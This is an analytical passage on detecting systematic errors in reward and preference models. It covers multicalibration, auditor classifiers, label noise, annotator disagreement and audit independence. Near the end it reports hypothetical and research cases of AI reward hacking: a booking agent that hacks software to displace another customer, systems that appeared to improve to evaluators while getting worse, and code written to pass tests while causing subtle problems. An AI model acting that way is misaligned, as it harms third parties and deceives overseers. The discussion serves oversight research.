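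Biased feedback is closer to a later problem, in which somebody has corrupted the labels for only some groups. In *Multigroup Robustness*, Hu, Peale and Shen (2024) proved that with suitably adapted multiaccuracy algorithms, the average prediction for each group changes by little more than the amount of corruption in that group's own data. This protects the contexts outside the hard set but does not repair those inside it.

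### Multicalibration, and a test on preference data

A multiaccurate model can still make errors that cancel out within a group. If it gives 90% to cases with a true rate of 80%, and 60% to equally many cases in the same group with a true rate of 70%, the group's average residual is zero. *Multicalibration*, also from Hébert-Johnson and co-authors, prevents this by requiring the average residual to be near zero for each band of predictions within each group.

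*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) makes multicalibration practical on large datasets. The method, used at Meta, needs a list of features instead of a list of groups. It fits decision trees to the labels with the model's current prediction as an extra input, updates the prediction, and repeats until the loss on held-out data stops falling. Across eleven datasets, it reduced the statistical evidence of miscalibration in the worst group by 56% on average, compared with 1.4% for the 2018 algorithm. In live tests on 27 of Meta's models, 24 did significantly better with MCGrad than with their previous standard calibration method, although these are the company's own results.

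Dataset size matters here. The reduction was 93% on a dataset of 3.2 million people, 4% on one of 30,000, and 3% on the smallest, which had 11,000 people and little measurable error to remove. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) also reports cases where the uncorrected model already had low multicalibration error. An audit of a few hundred labels is far smaller than any of these datasets. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) cites a result that the number of labels needed grows with roughly the inverse cube of the permitted error, so halving the permitted error takes about eight times as many labels.

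Other papers change what goes into the correction. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) uses the model's chain of thought as well as the prompt and answer, and *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) tries to replace clean calibration labels with weaker ones.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applied MCGrad to human preferences, and is the closest of these tests to the problem that Gaikwad describes. A language model judge takes a prompt and two responses and outputs its confidence that people would prefer the first one. The researchers computed an embedding of each response, subtracted one from the other, and gave MCGrad a compressed version of the difference along with the judge's confidence. They trained MCGrad on human preferences to correct that confidence, and kept all comparisons for the same prompt in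 the same cross-validation fold.

On five datasets, the correction raised the judge's accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points. On the largest, with 73,900 comparisons, accuracy rose from 63% to 69%. By the paper's measure, the correction typically reduced error by about 64% for bias towards a position in the prompt, 60% for length bias, and 46% for the judge's preference for models from its own family. The inputs did not name any of these biases. On the smallest dataset, with 709 comparisons, the corrected judge was only as accurate as the best competing method.

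This is good evidence that errors about preferences follow patterns that a second model can learn. It is weaker evidence for a residual-based detector, for two reasons. First, the calibration labels are ordinary preference data, such as chatbot users' votes, rather than careful audit labels, and the paper acknowledges that the method inherits the limitations of its labels. Second, the judge was a general language model following a prompt, and a preference model fitted to the same kind of votes would have less of a pattern left in its residuals.

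The design is also very different from an x-only detector. Subtracting one response's embedding from the other removes much of what the two responses share, including their topic. The remaining difference gives little information about which prompts are risky.

When the researchers added explicit indicators for position, length and model family, the error from length bias fell by another 32% on average. An indicator is therefore worth adding when a developer suspects a particular bias, even though the method can work without one.

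### A reward model for robots

Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, used a method very close to the one Gaikwad describes in a single sentence, but for robot arms instead of chatbots. They trained a reward model, froze it, compared its predictions with careful measurements on separate data, and trained a classifier to recognise large overestimates.

For each starting position, the team had several candidate sequences of actions. A video model generated a clip of what each sequence would look like, and the reward model gave the clip a predicted utility. The team had also run every sequence in a simulator, where a formula turned the outcome into an executed utility on the same scale, based on progress, correctness, handling, safety and stability. A candidate counted as a *mismatch* if it met all of these conditions:

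- The predicted utility was at least 0.58.
- The executed utility was at most 0.42.
- The gap between them was at least 0.20.

A candidate with a prediction of 0.65 and an outcome of 0.40 is a mismatch. A candidate with a prediction of 0.70 and an outcome of 0.45 has the same gap of 0.25, but it doesn't count as a mismatch because its outcome isn't low enough.

The auditor is a small neural network with about 25,000 parameters. Its inputs are the reward model's predictions, measures of their uncertainty, and technical properties of the clip such as brightness and blur. It never receives the executed outcome when it assigns a risk.

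The test took the reward model's top-ranked candidate from each of 384 starting positions. In 310 cases, that candidate differed from the existing default sequence, and 23 of those 310 were mismatches. The auditor's AUROC was 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the chance that the auditor gives a randomly chosen mismatch a higher risk than a randomly chosen candidate that isn't a mismatch.

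Of the fifth of candidates that the auditor rated riskiest, 22.58% were mismatches (14 of 62), compared with 1.61% of the fifth it rated safest (1 of 62). The paper doesn't give a true or false positive rate, but both can be calculated from the counts. Flagging the riskiest fifth would catch 14 of the 23 mismatches, a true positive rate (τ) of about 0.61. It would also flag 48 of the 287 other candidates, a false positive rate (φ) of about 0.17. Because there were so few mismatches, τ is uncertain, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 0.41 to 0.78.

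These rates look less impressive compared with simply flagging every candidate whose predicted utility is at least 0.58, which requires no auditor. That rule would flag 142 of the 310 candidates and catch every mismatch, because mismatches must by definition meet that threshold.

| Rule | Flagged | Mismatches caught | τ | φ | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the riskiest fifth | 62 | 14 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 23% |
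| Flag every prediction of 0.58 or more | 142 | 23 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 16% |

The simple rule's AUROC is 168/287 + ½ × 119/287 = 0.79, slightly better than the auditor's 0.77. The first term is the share of other candidates that the rule ranks below every mismatch, and the second is half the share that it ties with a mismatch. The auditor's overall AUROC is therefore weak evidence that it learned anything beyond the reward model's own score. Its AUROC on the 142 high-scoring candidates alone is a better measure, because the simple rule can't separate mismatches from other candidates there. That AUROC was 0.73, so the auditor did find some signal that the rule misses.

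Some of the 48 false alarms were also harmful candidates. In the riskiest fifth, 81% of candidates had a lower executed utility than the default sequence, compared with 42% in the safest fifth. The detector would therefore be more useful to a developer who wanted to avoid bad replacements in general than its precision of 23% suggests.

Kong and colleagues also tested whether the auditor needed to be a neural network. They used each method to choose 111 of the 310 candidates to replace the default, and counted how many were improvements. Random choice would give 33 on average. Ranking by predicted advantage gave 47, logistic regression 52, and the auditor 58. Logistic regression achieved about three quarters of the auditor's gain over chance, which is encouraging when there are too few labels for a neural network. The auditor gave only 51 when its inputs did not include the predicted utility.

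Kong and colleagues tested an auditor's effect on robot policies trained to imitate 800 selected sequences. A candidate replaced the default if its predicted utility was more than 0.15 higher. The full method also required the auditor's risk estimate to be 0.50 or less. Adding the audit raised the policies' success rate from 74.78% to 76.25%. Choosing the same number of replacements at random from the eligible candidates gave only 74.15%, which suggests that the gain didn't come simply from making fewer replacements.

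With the same number of replacements, logistic regression reached 75.65%. The auditor had 36 more successes in 6,000 trials. It was ahead in all three training runs, but those runs used the same selected sequences, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the auditor were retrained. In one of the four task groups, the success rate was one point lower than from training on the defaults alone.

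The team then applied the reward model and auditor, unchanged, to videos of a real robot arm. From 60 sets of five recorded attempts, the reward model alone selected 35 attempts that completed the task cleanly. With the audit, it selected 42. The test was small, but it suggests the auditor had learned more than the quirks of one simulator.

Labels are the biggest obstacle to carrying these results over to preference models. The simulator measures each outcome directly, so there are no judges who might disagree or share the reward model's bias. It also allowed the collection of 32,000 pairs of clips and runs for training and evaluating the reward model and auditor. Collecting that many careful human audit labels would be extremely expensive.

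### Searching for groups of errors

Slice discovery is the search for what a model's mistakes have in common. A *slice* is a recognisable group of cases on which the model does badly, such as toxic comments about one religion. The usual methods group errors without human labels for the groups. *Domino* (Eyuboglu et al., 2022) comes from a line of work that also describes slices in words. Johnson et al. (2023) ran a human evaluation of slice discovery.

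*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) adds a person who says whether each example picked by the algorithm belongs to the slice. A classifier learns from each answer and helps pick the next example. The team simulated this on a public dataset of online comments, using embeddings from the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The most effective strategy was to ask about the examples whose classification was least certain.

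For a slice called "disagree", the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 available labels (2%). A simpler linear classifier needed 3,500 labels to reach 81.0% on the same embeddings. The linear classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels when it used sparse features, extracted by another network from Llama's internal activations. Slices with obvious vocabulary, such as comments that mention women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels. Accuracy on the "disagree" and "sad" slices, which depend on readers' reactions, in some cases barely improved with fewer than 1,000. A bias towards flattery could need few labels or many, depending on whether users state their opinions in recognisable words.

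These accuracies are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how common the slices are. If 15% of comments belonged to "disagree", a classifier that always answered no would score 85%. The accuracies are also optimistic because each is the highest test accuracy the method reached at any point.

The experiment also differs from residual-based detection in a more basic way, because it measured how well the classifier recognised membership in slices that people had defined in advance, not whether a model made more mistakes in those slices. The budget of 250 labels covers only the questions about membership, and the method assumes that every comment already has a correct toxicity label. The equivalent for a preference model would be a careful audit label on every comparison in the pool, which is the expensive part. Active slice discovery could still help after an audit, when a developer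 has found a few similar errors and wants to know which other audited comparisons belong with them.

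## Are the errors of language reward models predictable enough to flag?

The errors of language reward models follow patterns, but nearly all the patterns researchers have found are in the responses, and some are visible only once you know which response people chose. There is very little evidence that a detector could find the errors from the prompt alone, as Gaikwad's proposal requires.

The two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse. In the earlier example, a reward model is overconfident by 30 percentage points on the 20% of pairs where one response is much longer, and calibrated on the rest. If such pairs are equally common for every prompt, an x-only detector can do no better than chance. If the cause is flattery, the bad pairs could all come from the 20% of prompts in which the user states an opinion, and a good x-only detector could find all of those prompts. The errors are equal in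 number and size in both cases, and a study of response pairs could find a pattern in either.

### Which pairs a reward model gets wrong

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) studied an openly available OpenAssistant reward model with 435 million parameters. Its training data included HH-RLHF, a collection of 160,800 pairs of conversations in which people had marked the more helpful or less harmful one. The team looked for errors in those same pairs.

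The model gave the higher score to the rejected text in 26% of pairs, a rate the team calls *alignment resistance*. The abstract applies this figure to the pairs where a language model disagreed with the human labels, but the results section gives it as a share of all pairs. An earlier version of the reward model, which had not trained on HH-RLHF, got 43% of the pairs wrong. The extra training corrected errors on 26% of all pairs and introduced errors on another 8%.

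To find out what the model rewarded, the team had GPT-4 Turbo label every text for 19 features. Two were the intended goals, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 included eloquence, positive sentiment and sexual content. With the other features held constant, the trained model scored harmless texts 2.09 points higher than harmful ones, whereas the earlier version had scored them 0.85 points lower. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81.

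A second regression used the features to predict whether the model would agree with the human label. Errors were more likely when the rejected text had attractive features, such as harmlessness, helpfulness or eloquence, and when the chosen text had unattractive ones, such as sexual content. Errors were also more common when the two texts were similar.

A detector can't use most of these predictors, because they depend on which response people reject, and that isn't known until people choose. The predictors also don't show that the model is miscalibrated. Suppose that 100 pairs each contain one harmless and one harmful response, the model gives the harmless one an 80% chance of being chosen, and annotators choose it 80 times. The model is calibrated on these pairs, but its 20 "errors" are the pairs in which the rejected response is harmless. In a regression like SEAL's, having a harmless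 rejected response would therefore predict the errors perfectly.

Many of the errors may also reflect doubtful human labels. The team inferred GPT-4 Turbo's preferences from its helpfulness and harmlessness labels, which showed no preference in 73% of pairs. The agreement rates in the paper are too high to include those pairs, so they must describe the other 27%. Within that 27%, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human labels on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model got right, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong and 47% of those that the model got wrong only after training.

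If these groups are as common among the 27% as in the whole dataset, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the reward model rather than the humans on (0.18 × 0.66 + 0.08 × 0.53) / 0.26 = 62% of the reward model's errors. Two models can share a bias, so this doesn't prove the humans wrong. But when Revel and colleagues read pairs themselves, they often couldn't tell the two texts apart, and they conclude that label noise is partly responsible. Careful audit labels would remove some of these apparent errors, which would weaken the pattern.

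A detector could use versions of the features that don't depend on which response won, such as whether exactly one response is a refusal. The paper doesn't test how well these versions would predict errors on new pairs.

Its only evidence about types of prompt is a comparison between datasets. Alignment resistance was 26% on HH-RLHF, 49% on a question-answering dataset, and 66% on a summarization dataset. If correct, these figures would mean that knowing the task helps predict errors. However, a 66% error rate is worse than guessing, and the model had also trained on the summaries, so this figure needs checking. A higher error rate could also mean that annotators disagreed more about summaries, in which case the model would not necessarily be overconfident on them.

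### Patterns in the preferred answers

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated the search for patterns by having GPT-4o read small batches of examples without their labels and propose superficial patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for a text. A pattern might check whether a response has more than 300 words. They kept a pattern if it was associated with a label at an odds ratio of at least 1.5, passed a significance test corrected for the number of patterns tried, and met both criteria again on held-out data.

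They applied the search to RewardBench 2, a reward model benchmark with six subsets. For each subset, the table gives the number of patterns that survived and one of the strongest.

| Subset | Patterns that survived | Example | Response more often | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Safety | 61 | Refusal of a prompt about personal information | Chosen | 161 |
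| Math | 4 | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | 3 | Section headers | Chosen | 2.8 |
| Ties | 195 | Bulleted list with fewer than 10 words | Chosen | 4.4 |
| Precise IF | 0 of 95 candidates | None | – | – |

Odds ratios can make a pattern sound more reliable than it is. In the Factuality subset, the odds of being chosen were 2.83 times as high for responses with section headers as for those without. Yet 47% of responses with headers were chosen, which implies about 24% for those without (odds of 0.89 / 2.83 = 0.31). Responses with headers were chosen about twice as often, but they were still slightly more likely to be rejected than chosen.

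Some of the patterns may also come from single questions. One that survived in the Ties subset is that the response names a house at Harry Potter's school, which is hard to explain unless one question asked for such a name and had several correct answers. The procedure splits the data so that both halves have the same proportions of chosen and rejected responses, but Ravuru and Srivastava don't say that it keeps responses to the same prompt together. If the two halves share prompts, a pattern can pass the second check without applying to any new question.

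The more important limitation is that this experiment did not use a reward model. The patterns distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones, and a reward model that favours refusals of requests for personal information may be correct. To find errors, someone would have to run a reward model on the same pairs and check whether its residuals are larger where a pattern is present.

UNMASK's other experiments show why that step is necessary. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the search found ten patterns. The researchers edited each pattern out of the text and measured the change in the model's prediction. One language model relied on nine of the patterns and another on six. On film reviews, the researchers could test 13 patterns this way, and the model relied on none. A pattern in the data therefore may not appear in a model's errors.

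The failure on the Precise IF subset, which tests whether a response follows exact instructions, is ambiguous in the same way. The chosen responses may share no superficial pattern, or they may share one that GPT-4o's proposed patterns could not express. A reward model could still make highly predictable errors on that subset, for instance by ignoring every instruction about word counts.

Nearly all the surviving patterns describe only the response. The main exceptions are a few that combine the prompt with the response, such as refusals of prompts about personal information. But the type of prompt may also help predict errors. Responses with more than three bullet points tended to be rejected in the Focus subset, while responses with section headers tended to succeed in Factuality. A reward model that gave higher scores to formatting everywhere would tend to be right on Factuality prompts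 and wrong on Focus prompts. Its errors would then cluster by type of prompt, even though its bias is towards a feature of the response. None of these studies checked whether this happens.

Benchmarks probably make such clusters look sharper than they would be in practice. RewardBench 2 groups its prompts by the ability they test, but a real conversation may require accuracy, brevity and tact at once. A detector built on a benchmark would need testing on ordinary prompts before anyone relied on it.

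### Sending doubtful pairs to people

Other researchers have built systems that use a cheap label where it seems reliable and pay for a better one elsewhere. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, reported large gains from sending selected pairs to people. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair of responses.
2. A reward model trains on those labels.
3. The system sorts the pairs by the reward model's score for GPT-4o's choice minus its score for the other response.
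4. Pairs at the very bottom, where the reward model strongly contradicts GPT-4o, have their labels flipped automatically. People label the pairs just above them.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, repeated several times to give them more weight, and on the AI labels in which the system has most confidence. The process then starts again from step 3.

On HH-RLHF, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6% for the final reward model, with human labels for 6% of the pairs. On a dataset of summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%, with human labels for 7%. The human labels were the ones already in the datasets, so the experiment measures how well the method recovers existing labels, including their mistakes.

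Part of this gain is good evidence that the errors follow a pattern. Human labels on 6% of the pairs could directly correct at most 6% of the dataset, which would raise GPT-4o's accuracy to 80.7%. Automatic flipping doesn't explain the other nine points, because without any human labels accuracy was only 75.7% after five rounds. The reward model must have applied what it learned from the human labels to pairs that no human had labelled. GPT-4o's mistakes were therefore regular enough for another model to learn, although 6% of a dataset as large as HH-RLHF is more than 9,000 labels.

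It is much less clear that the system picked the right pairs. Xu and colleagues report that its accuracy gain per human label on HH-RLHF was 15.9 times that from labelling random pairs, which implies that random labels raised accuracy by about one point. But the random baseline kept GPT-4o's labels for all the other pairs, while the full method also filtered those labels and repeated the human ones. When the team switched off filtering and repetition but chose pairs in the same way, accuracy rose only from 75.0% to 75.8% with slightly fewer labels, about the same gain as from random labels. The results don't include a fair test of the selection, which would combine random pairs with filtering and repetition.

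The reported accuracy also warrants some caution. After the method relabelled the full dataset, its reward model agreed with the test labels on 91.8% of HH-RLHF pairs, whereas the OpenAssistant model reached 74% on pairs it had trained on. The models differ, but a gap this large suggests that the two teams didn't test on equivalent data.

RLTHF's sorting step resembles a residual-based detector. The difference in scores determines the predicted probability, so sorting by it is the same as sorting by how far the reward model's prediction is from the label it was trained on. These are training residuals, which cannot expose a bias that the reward model has learned. If GPT-4o consistently preferred longer answers and the reward model learned to do the same, the affected pairs would be near the top of the list, and RLTHF would treat them as its most reliable labels. The only safeguard is that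 people check a sample from the top of the list, less than 0.1% of the data.

Unlike Gaikwad's detector, Xu and colleagues' method also needs both responses and an AI label before it can rank a pair. It doesn't learn which prompts are risky, so a developer can't use it to choose which new prompts to send to annotators. Xu and colleagues chart how accuracy falls from the top of the ranking to the bottom, but don't report true or false positive rates.

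Several newer systems rely on a model's own confidence. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends uncertain pairs to a slower but more capable language model and leaves the rest to the reward model. *Trust or Escalate* (2025) accepts a language model judge's decision only when the judge is confident enough, and guarantees a user-chosen level of agreement with humans. *SCOPE* (2026) lets the user set an acceptable error rate for an AI judge, because such judges are often confident when they are wrong.

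It is sensible to get a second opinion on pairs where the model has low confidence, since even a calibrated model is wrong 45% of the time when it is 55% confident. But confidence is a poor guide to residuals. If a model gives flattering answers a 95% chance of being preferred and careful judges choose them 40% of the time, a rule that flags only uncertain pairs will miss all of these errors.

A guaranteed error rate, like overall accuracy, can hide a high error rate in a small group, because it is an average over all the decisions the system keeps. A system with a limit of 10% could be wrong on 60% of the kept pairs that involve flattery and still stay within the limit, if those were 5% of all kept pairs and it was wrong on 7% of the others.

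*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2026) comes closer to learning where a model fails. It trains a router on preference data to estimate how reliable each of several reward models is, then updates the router's choices during training. But a router only has to rank the reward models. If one is right 45% of the time on some kind of prompt and another 40%, the router should pick the first, whereas a detector should flag the prompt. And if all the reward models share a bias, switching between them won't help.

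### Testing whether the prompt is enough

A developer could check whether errors cluster by prompt before building an x-only detector. They would generate four responses to each prompt, split them into two pairs, collect an independent audit label for each pair, and multiply the two residuals. The label noise averages out, so the mean product equals the square of each prompt's mean residual, averaged over prompts. Subtracting the square of the overall mean residual leaves the variation between prompts, which is all that an x-only detector can use.

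In the length bias example, every prompt has a mean residual of 0.06, so the mean product is 0.06² = 0.0036, and subtracting the squared overall mean leaves zero. In the flattery example, a fifth of the prompts have a mean residual of 0.3 and the rest have zero. The overall mean is again 0.06, but the mean product is 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018, so the same subtraction leaves 0.0144.

Detecting this difference takes many labels. Single residuals typically have a standard deviation of about 0.45, so the product of two has a standard deviation of about 0.2. To put 0.0144 two standard errors above zero, the developer would need about (2 × 0.2 / 0.0144)² = 770 prompts, or 1,540 audit labels. If only 5% of prompts had the flattery problem, the remaining variation would be 0.05 × 0.3² − 0.015² = 0.0043, and the developer would need roughly 8,700 prompts. Comparing residuals on prompts that contain an opinion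 with those on other prompts would take far fewer labels, but the developer would have to suspect flattery first.

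## What happens when the audit labels are wrong or people disagree?

A residual-based detector finds only the differences between the preference model's judgements and the auditors'. As in the earlier flattery example, it misses any mistake that both make. When only the auditors are wrong, it flags contexts where the model is right.

Gaikwad asks for a held-out audit set but doesn't say that its labels should be better than the training labels. An invented example shows why they have to be. On some kind of prompt, the training raters choose the longer of two answers 70% of the time, whereas careful judgement would choose it 40% of the time. A model fitted to these raters gives the longer answer a 70% chance, so p is 0.7. The mean residual, p − q, depends on who does the audit:

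- If the same raters do it, q is 0.7 and the mean residual is 0.
- If careful judges do it, q is 0.4 and the mean residual is 0.3.
- If a share s of the audit labels carries the raters' bias and the rest are careful, q is 0.7s + 0.4(1 − s), and the mean residual is 0.3(1 − s).

If half the audit labels are biased, the model's error looks half as large as it is. A developer with a tolerance of 0.2 would miss the error once more than a third of the labels were biased, and collecting more labels of the same quality wouldn't help.

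As in the earlier tax law example, the model could make the same error after sound training if these prompts were so rare that it relied on a general preference for longer responses.

| Training labels | Audit labels | Mean residual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Careful | 0.3 | The detector can find the error, and more labels from the same raters would entrench it |
| Biased | Share the model's error | 0 | The detector misses the error |
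| Sound but scarce | Careful | 0.3 | The detector can find the error, and more ordinary labels would fix it |
| Sound but scarce | Share the model's error | 0 | The detector misses the error |

The training labels make no difference to the residual, so choosing a remedy takes the direct comparison of ordinary and careful labels mentioned earlier.

A bad audit can make a preference model appear biased even when it has learned correctly from plentiful, sound labels. If such a model gives the longer answer a 40% chance of being preferred, it favors the shorter one with p = 0.6. Hurried auditors who choose the longer answer 70% of the time agree with the model on only 30% of pairs, so the mean residual is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. A careful audit of a biased model can produce the same residual. A developer who adjusted the model to match these audit labels would train the auditors' bias into it.

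Random mistakes by careless auditors can also make a calibrated model look overconfident. If auditors guess on a share g of pairs and the model is otherwise calibrated, q is p(1 − g) + 0.5g, and the mean residual is g(p − 0.5). If they guess on a quarter of pairs, a model that is correctly 90% confident looks overconfident by 10 percentage points. The effect is largest on the easiest questions, because guessing lowers agreement most there.

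### How dependable are preference labels?

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested annotators for *choice blindness*, psychologists' term for a person's failure to notice when someone reverses their choice. Fifty crowd workers each compared 20 pairs of short responses from HH-RLHF. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed each worker the response they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. The workers objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

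The experiment shows that a written justification is a poor check on a label. It doesn't show that the original choices were wrong, because the swap came after the choice. In 21% of the swaps, workers justified their supposed choice with details from the response they had rejected. One worker had chosen an explanation involving the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of a response that called Lucifer a planet. In another 34.5%, the justification fitted the response they had actually chosen, yet they didn't report a mix-up. Most of the remaining justifications were too vague to match to either response. The page showed only one response, so workers might catch more swaps on a platform that shows both.

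Wu also found that the workers' own choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. Two people picked at random would agree only that often even if 67.5% of people favoured the same response in every pair (0.675² + 0.325² = 56.1%). They would also agree that often if people were unanimous on 12.2% of pairs and guessed on the other 87.8%. An auditor with one label per pair can't tell these situations apart.

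To test how label errors affect a reward model, Wu randomly swapped some of the HH-RLHF training labels and measured how far, on average, the model scored the chosen response above the rejected one on unaltered test pairs. This margin halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped for DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and 32.6% for Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Accuracy changed little, with DeBERTa losing 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were swapped and 4.5 when 30% were.

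Noisier labels should cause some of the shrinkage even in a well-fitted model, although Wu doesn't make this calculation. Suppose 80% of people prefer a response. After 16.3% of labels are randomly swapped, 0.8 × 0.837 + 0.2 × 0.163 = 70% favour it. The ideal lead in score falls from ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85, but the same response stays ahead, so accuracy doesn't change. With careful audit labels, the mean residual would be 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10. Residuals can therefore reveal damage that doesn't affect accuracy, but a detector that flags only overconfidence would miss it.

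Systematic label errors do more harm than random ones. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of training pairs where the preferred response led by the least, DeBERTa changed its preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 20% after the same number of random swaps. The labels on those close pairs were then all wrong in the same direction, so the model had no correct labels on similar pairs to offset them.

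Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, searched HH-RLHF for existing label errors. For each pair, they found the 15 most similar prompts and showed a language model one of them, with its label, as an example. They then measured how much the example changed the probability that the model gave to the pair's own label. Labels that conflict with those on similar prompts produce unusual changes. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each of the 8,500 pairs with the most unusual changes, about 5% of the dataset, with the similar pair that contradicted it most.

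Gemini marked the label as wrong in 32.4% of these pairs, compared with 14.9% of randomly chosen ones. Some mistakes are blatant. In one pair from the test set, a user who had been drinking asked about driving home, and the annotator preferred a reply that suggested trying it over one that offered to call a cab. A second audit covered HelpSteer2, whose annotators grade responses from 0 to 4. Gemini confirmed contradictory grades in 18 of 70 flagged comparisons and 4 of 70 unflagged ones.

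If the 14.9% is accurate, about one HH-RLHF label in seven is plainly wrong. But the team collected no new human labels, so the estimate rests only on Gemini's answers, and other language models often gave different ones. On 448 suspicious pairs from the test set, Gemini reported a contradiction in 38.4%, Llama 4 Maverick in 35.0%, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 25.2%. Any two of them agreed on 60–68% of pairs.

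Different levels of strictness can't explain most of the disagreement, although the paper mainly attributes it to them. If Claude had only been stricter, it would have confirmed a subset of the contradictions that Gemini confirmed, and the two would have agreed on 1 − (0.384 − 0.252) = 87% of pairs. If their verdicts had been unrelated, they would still have agreed on 0.384 × 0.252 + 0.616 × 0.748 = 56%. The observed agreement is much closer to 56%.

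Song and colleagues also retrained a model after reversing or deleting the labels that Gemini had rejected. Accuracy on the original human test labels rose from 68.45% to 68.96% in one run and 68.55% in another. Accuracy rose more on 142 test pairs, from 68.3% to 71.9% over five runs of each version. But Gemini had reversed the labels on those pairs too, so the gain shows that the model moved closer to Gemini, not necessarily to careful human judgement. The paper acknowledges that language models may agree with one another because they share assumptions.

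People's answers can also be unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared scores that the same person gave to identical or very similar items. In PRISM, a dataset of scored conversations with chatbots, 20% of these comparisons differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 16.7% of the ratings on three pairs of prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. Choosing between two responses may be easier than scoring one, so these figures could overstate the instability of preference labels.

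Individual raters' inconsistency doesn't cancel out. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored harm 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. It is unclear whether the new verdicts are better. A rater who gives every prompt 95 is perfectly consistent, which may partly explain why more consistent raters gave higher harm scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that raters' demographics, politics and behaviour were weak predictors of inconsistency, so an auditor can't easily screen people in advance.

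Repeat questions also miss the errors that matter most for a residual-based detector. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check. If the audit instructions repeat the vague wording of the training instructions, the auditors may misread it the same way the training raters did.

### When nobody is wrong

A large residual can also come from a legitimate disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had compared the same responses. They counted preferences as diverging if people disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them felt strongly. That happened on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

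The researchers then read samples of these pairs to work out why people disagreed. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in the responses were a cause in only 14% and 24%. Other disagreements were about formatting, taste, technical depth or whether to refuse. Some prompts had two reasonable readings. For example, when a user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, it described itself as a server in one response and displayed a command prompt in the other. Deciding on a cause takes judgement, and the researchers agreed with one another only moderately well.

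When people split evenly on a pair, a calibrated model predicts an even split, but reward models often favor one response more strongly. On HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict average helpfulness scores scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when people agreed and 1.22 points apart when they disagreed. A detector would be right to flag the model's predictions on the second group as overconfident. But asking better judges which response is correct won't resolve the disagreement, because these pairs have no single correct response.

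Voting can create this kind of overconfidence. Suppose each annotator has a 70% chance of preferring the longer answer, and the developer trains on the majority choice of five. The majority prefers the longer answer with probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84.

When training labels are combined by vote, the model learns to predict 84%. An audit with one judge per pair then gives q = 0.7 and a mean residual of 0.14, even if the judges have exactly the same tastes as the annotators. The auditor can avoid this by combining audit labels in the same way as the training labels. Voting doesn't fully explain decisive models, though, because Zhang and colleagues saw similar behaviour in models trained on every individual label.

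Differences between groups of people can have the same effect. In the opening example, the 70% might come from beginners who want a full explanation, and the 40% from experts who find it tedious. The mean residual is still 0.3, and whether that is an error depends on who will use the chatbot. An auditor can recruit judges from the intended users, or ask a narrower question, such as which answer contains fewer false statements. If people disagree because they read the question differently, the auditor should reword the question before treating the disagreement as a difference in values.

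### Making an audit more independent

An audit is most useful when its mistakes have different causes from the model's. Using experts and allowing extra time helps when the original annotators lacked knowledge or were in a hurry. In the HelpSteer2 audit, for example, an annotator had given full marks to a list of academic references that Song and colleagues couldn't verify, and a few minutes of searching would have raised doubts. But experts may like long, well-formatted answers as much as the original annotators did, and extra time doesn't help if the auditor lacks the relevant evidence.

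In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks an AI system to book a table at a full restaurant. The system hacks the booking software and replaces another customer's reservation with the user's. The user sees a confirmed booking and approves. An expert with an hour to review the booking would also approve, unless they could inspect what the system had done.

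Checking the outcome, when possible, is the most independent kind of audit. Auditors can run code, redo a calculation or read the log of an AI system's actions. Dragan describes research on tasks with a known measure of success, in which human evaluators thought a system was improving while its actual performance got worse. An audit based only on those evaluations would have missed the decline.

Outcome checks don't cover tone, tact or taste, and they can be incomplete. Dragan imagines a coding model that learns to write code that passes its tests but causes subtle problems in use. An audit that ran the same tests would miss those problems too.

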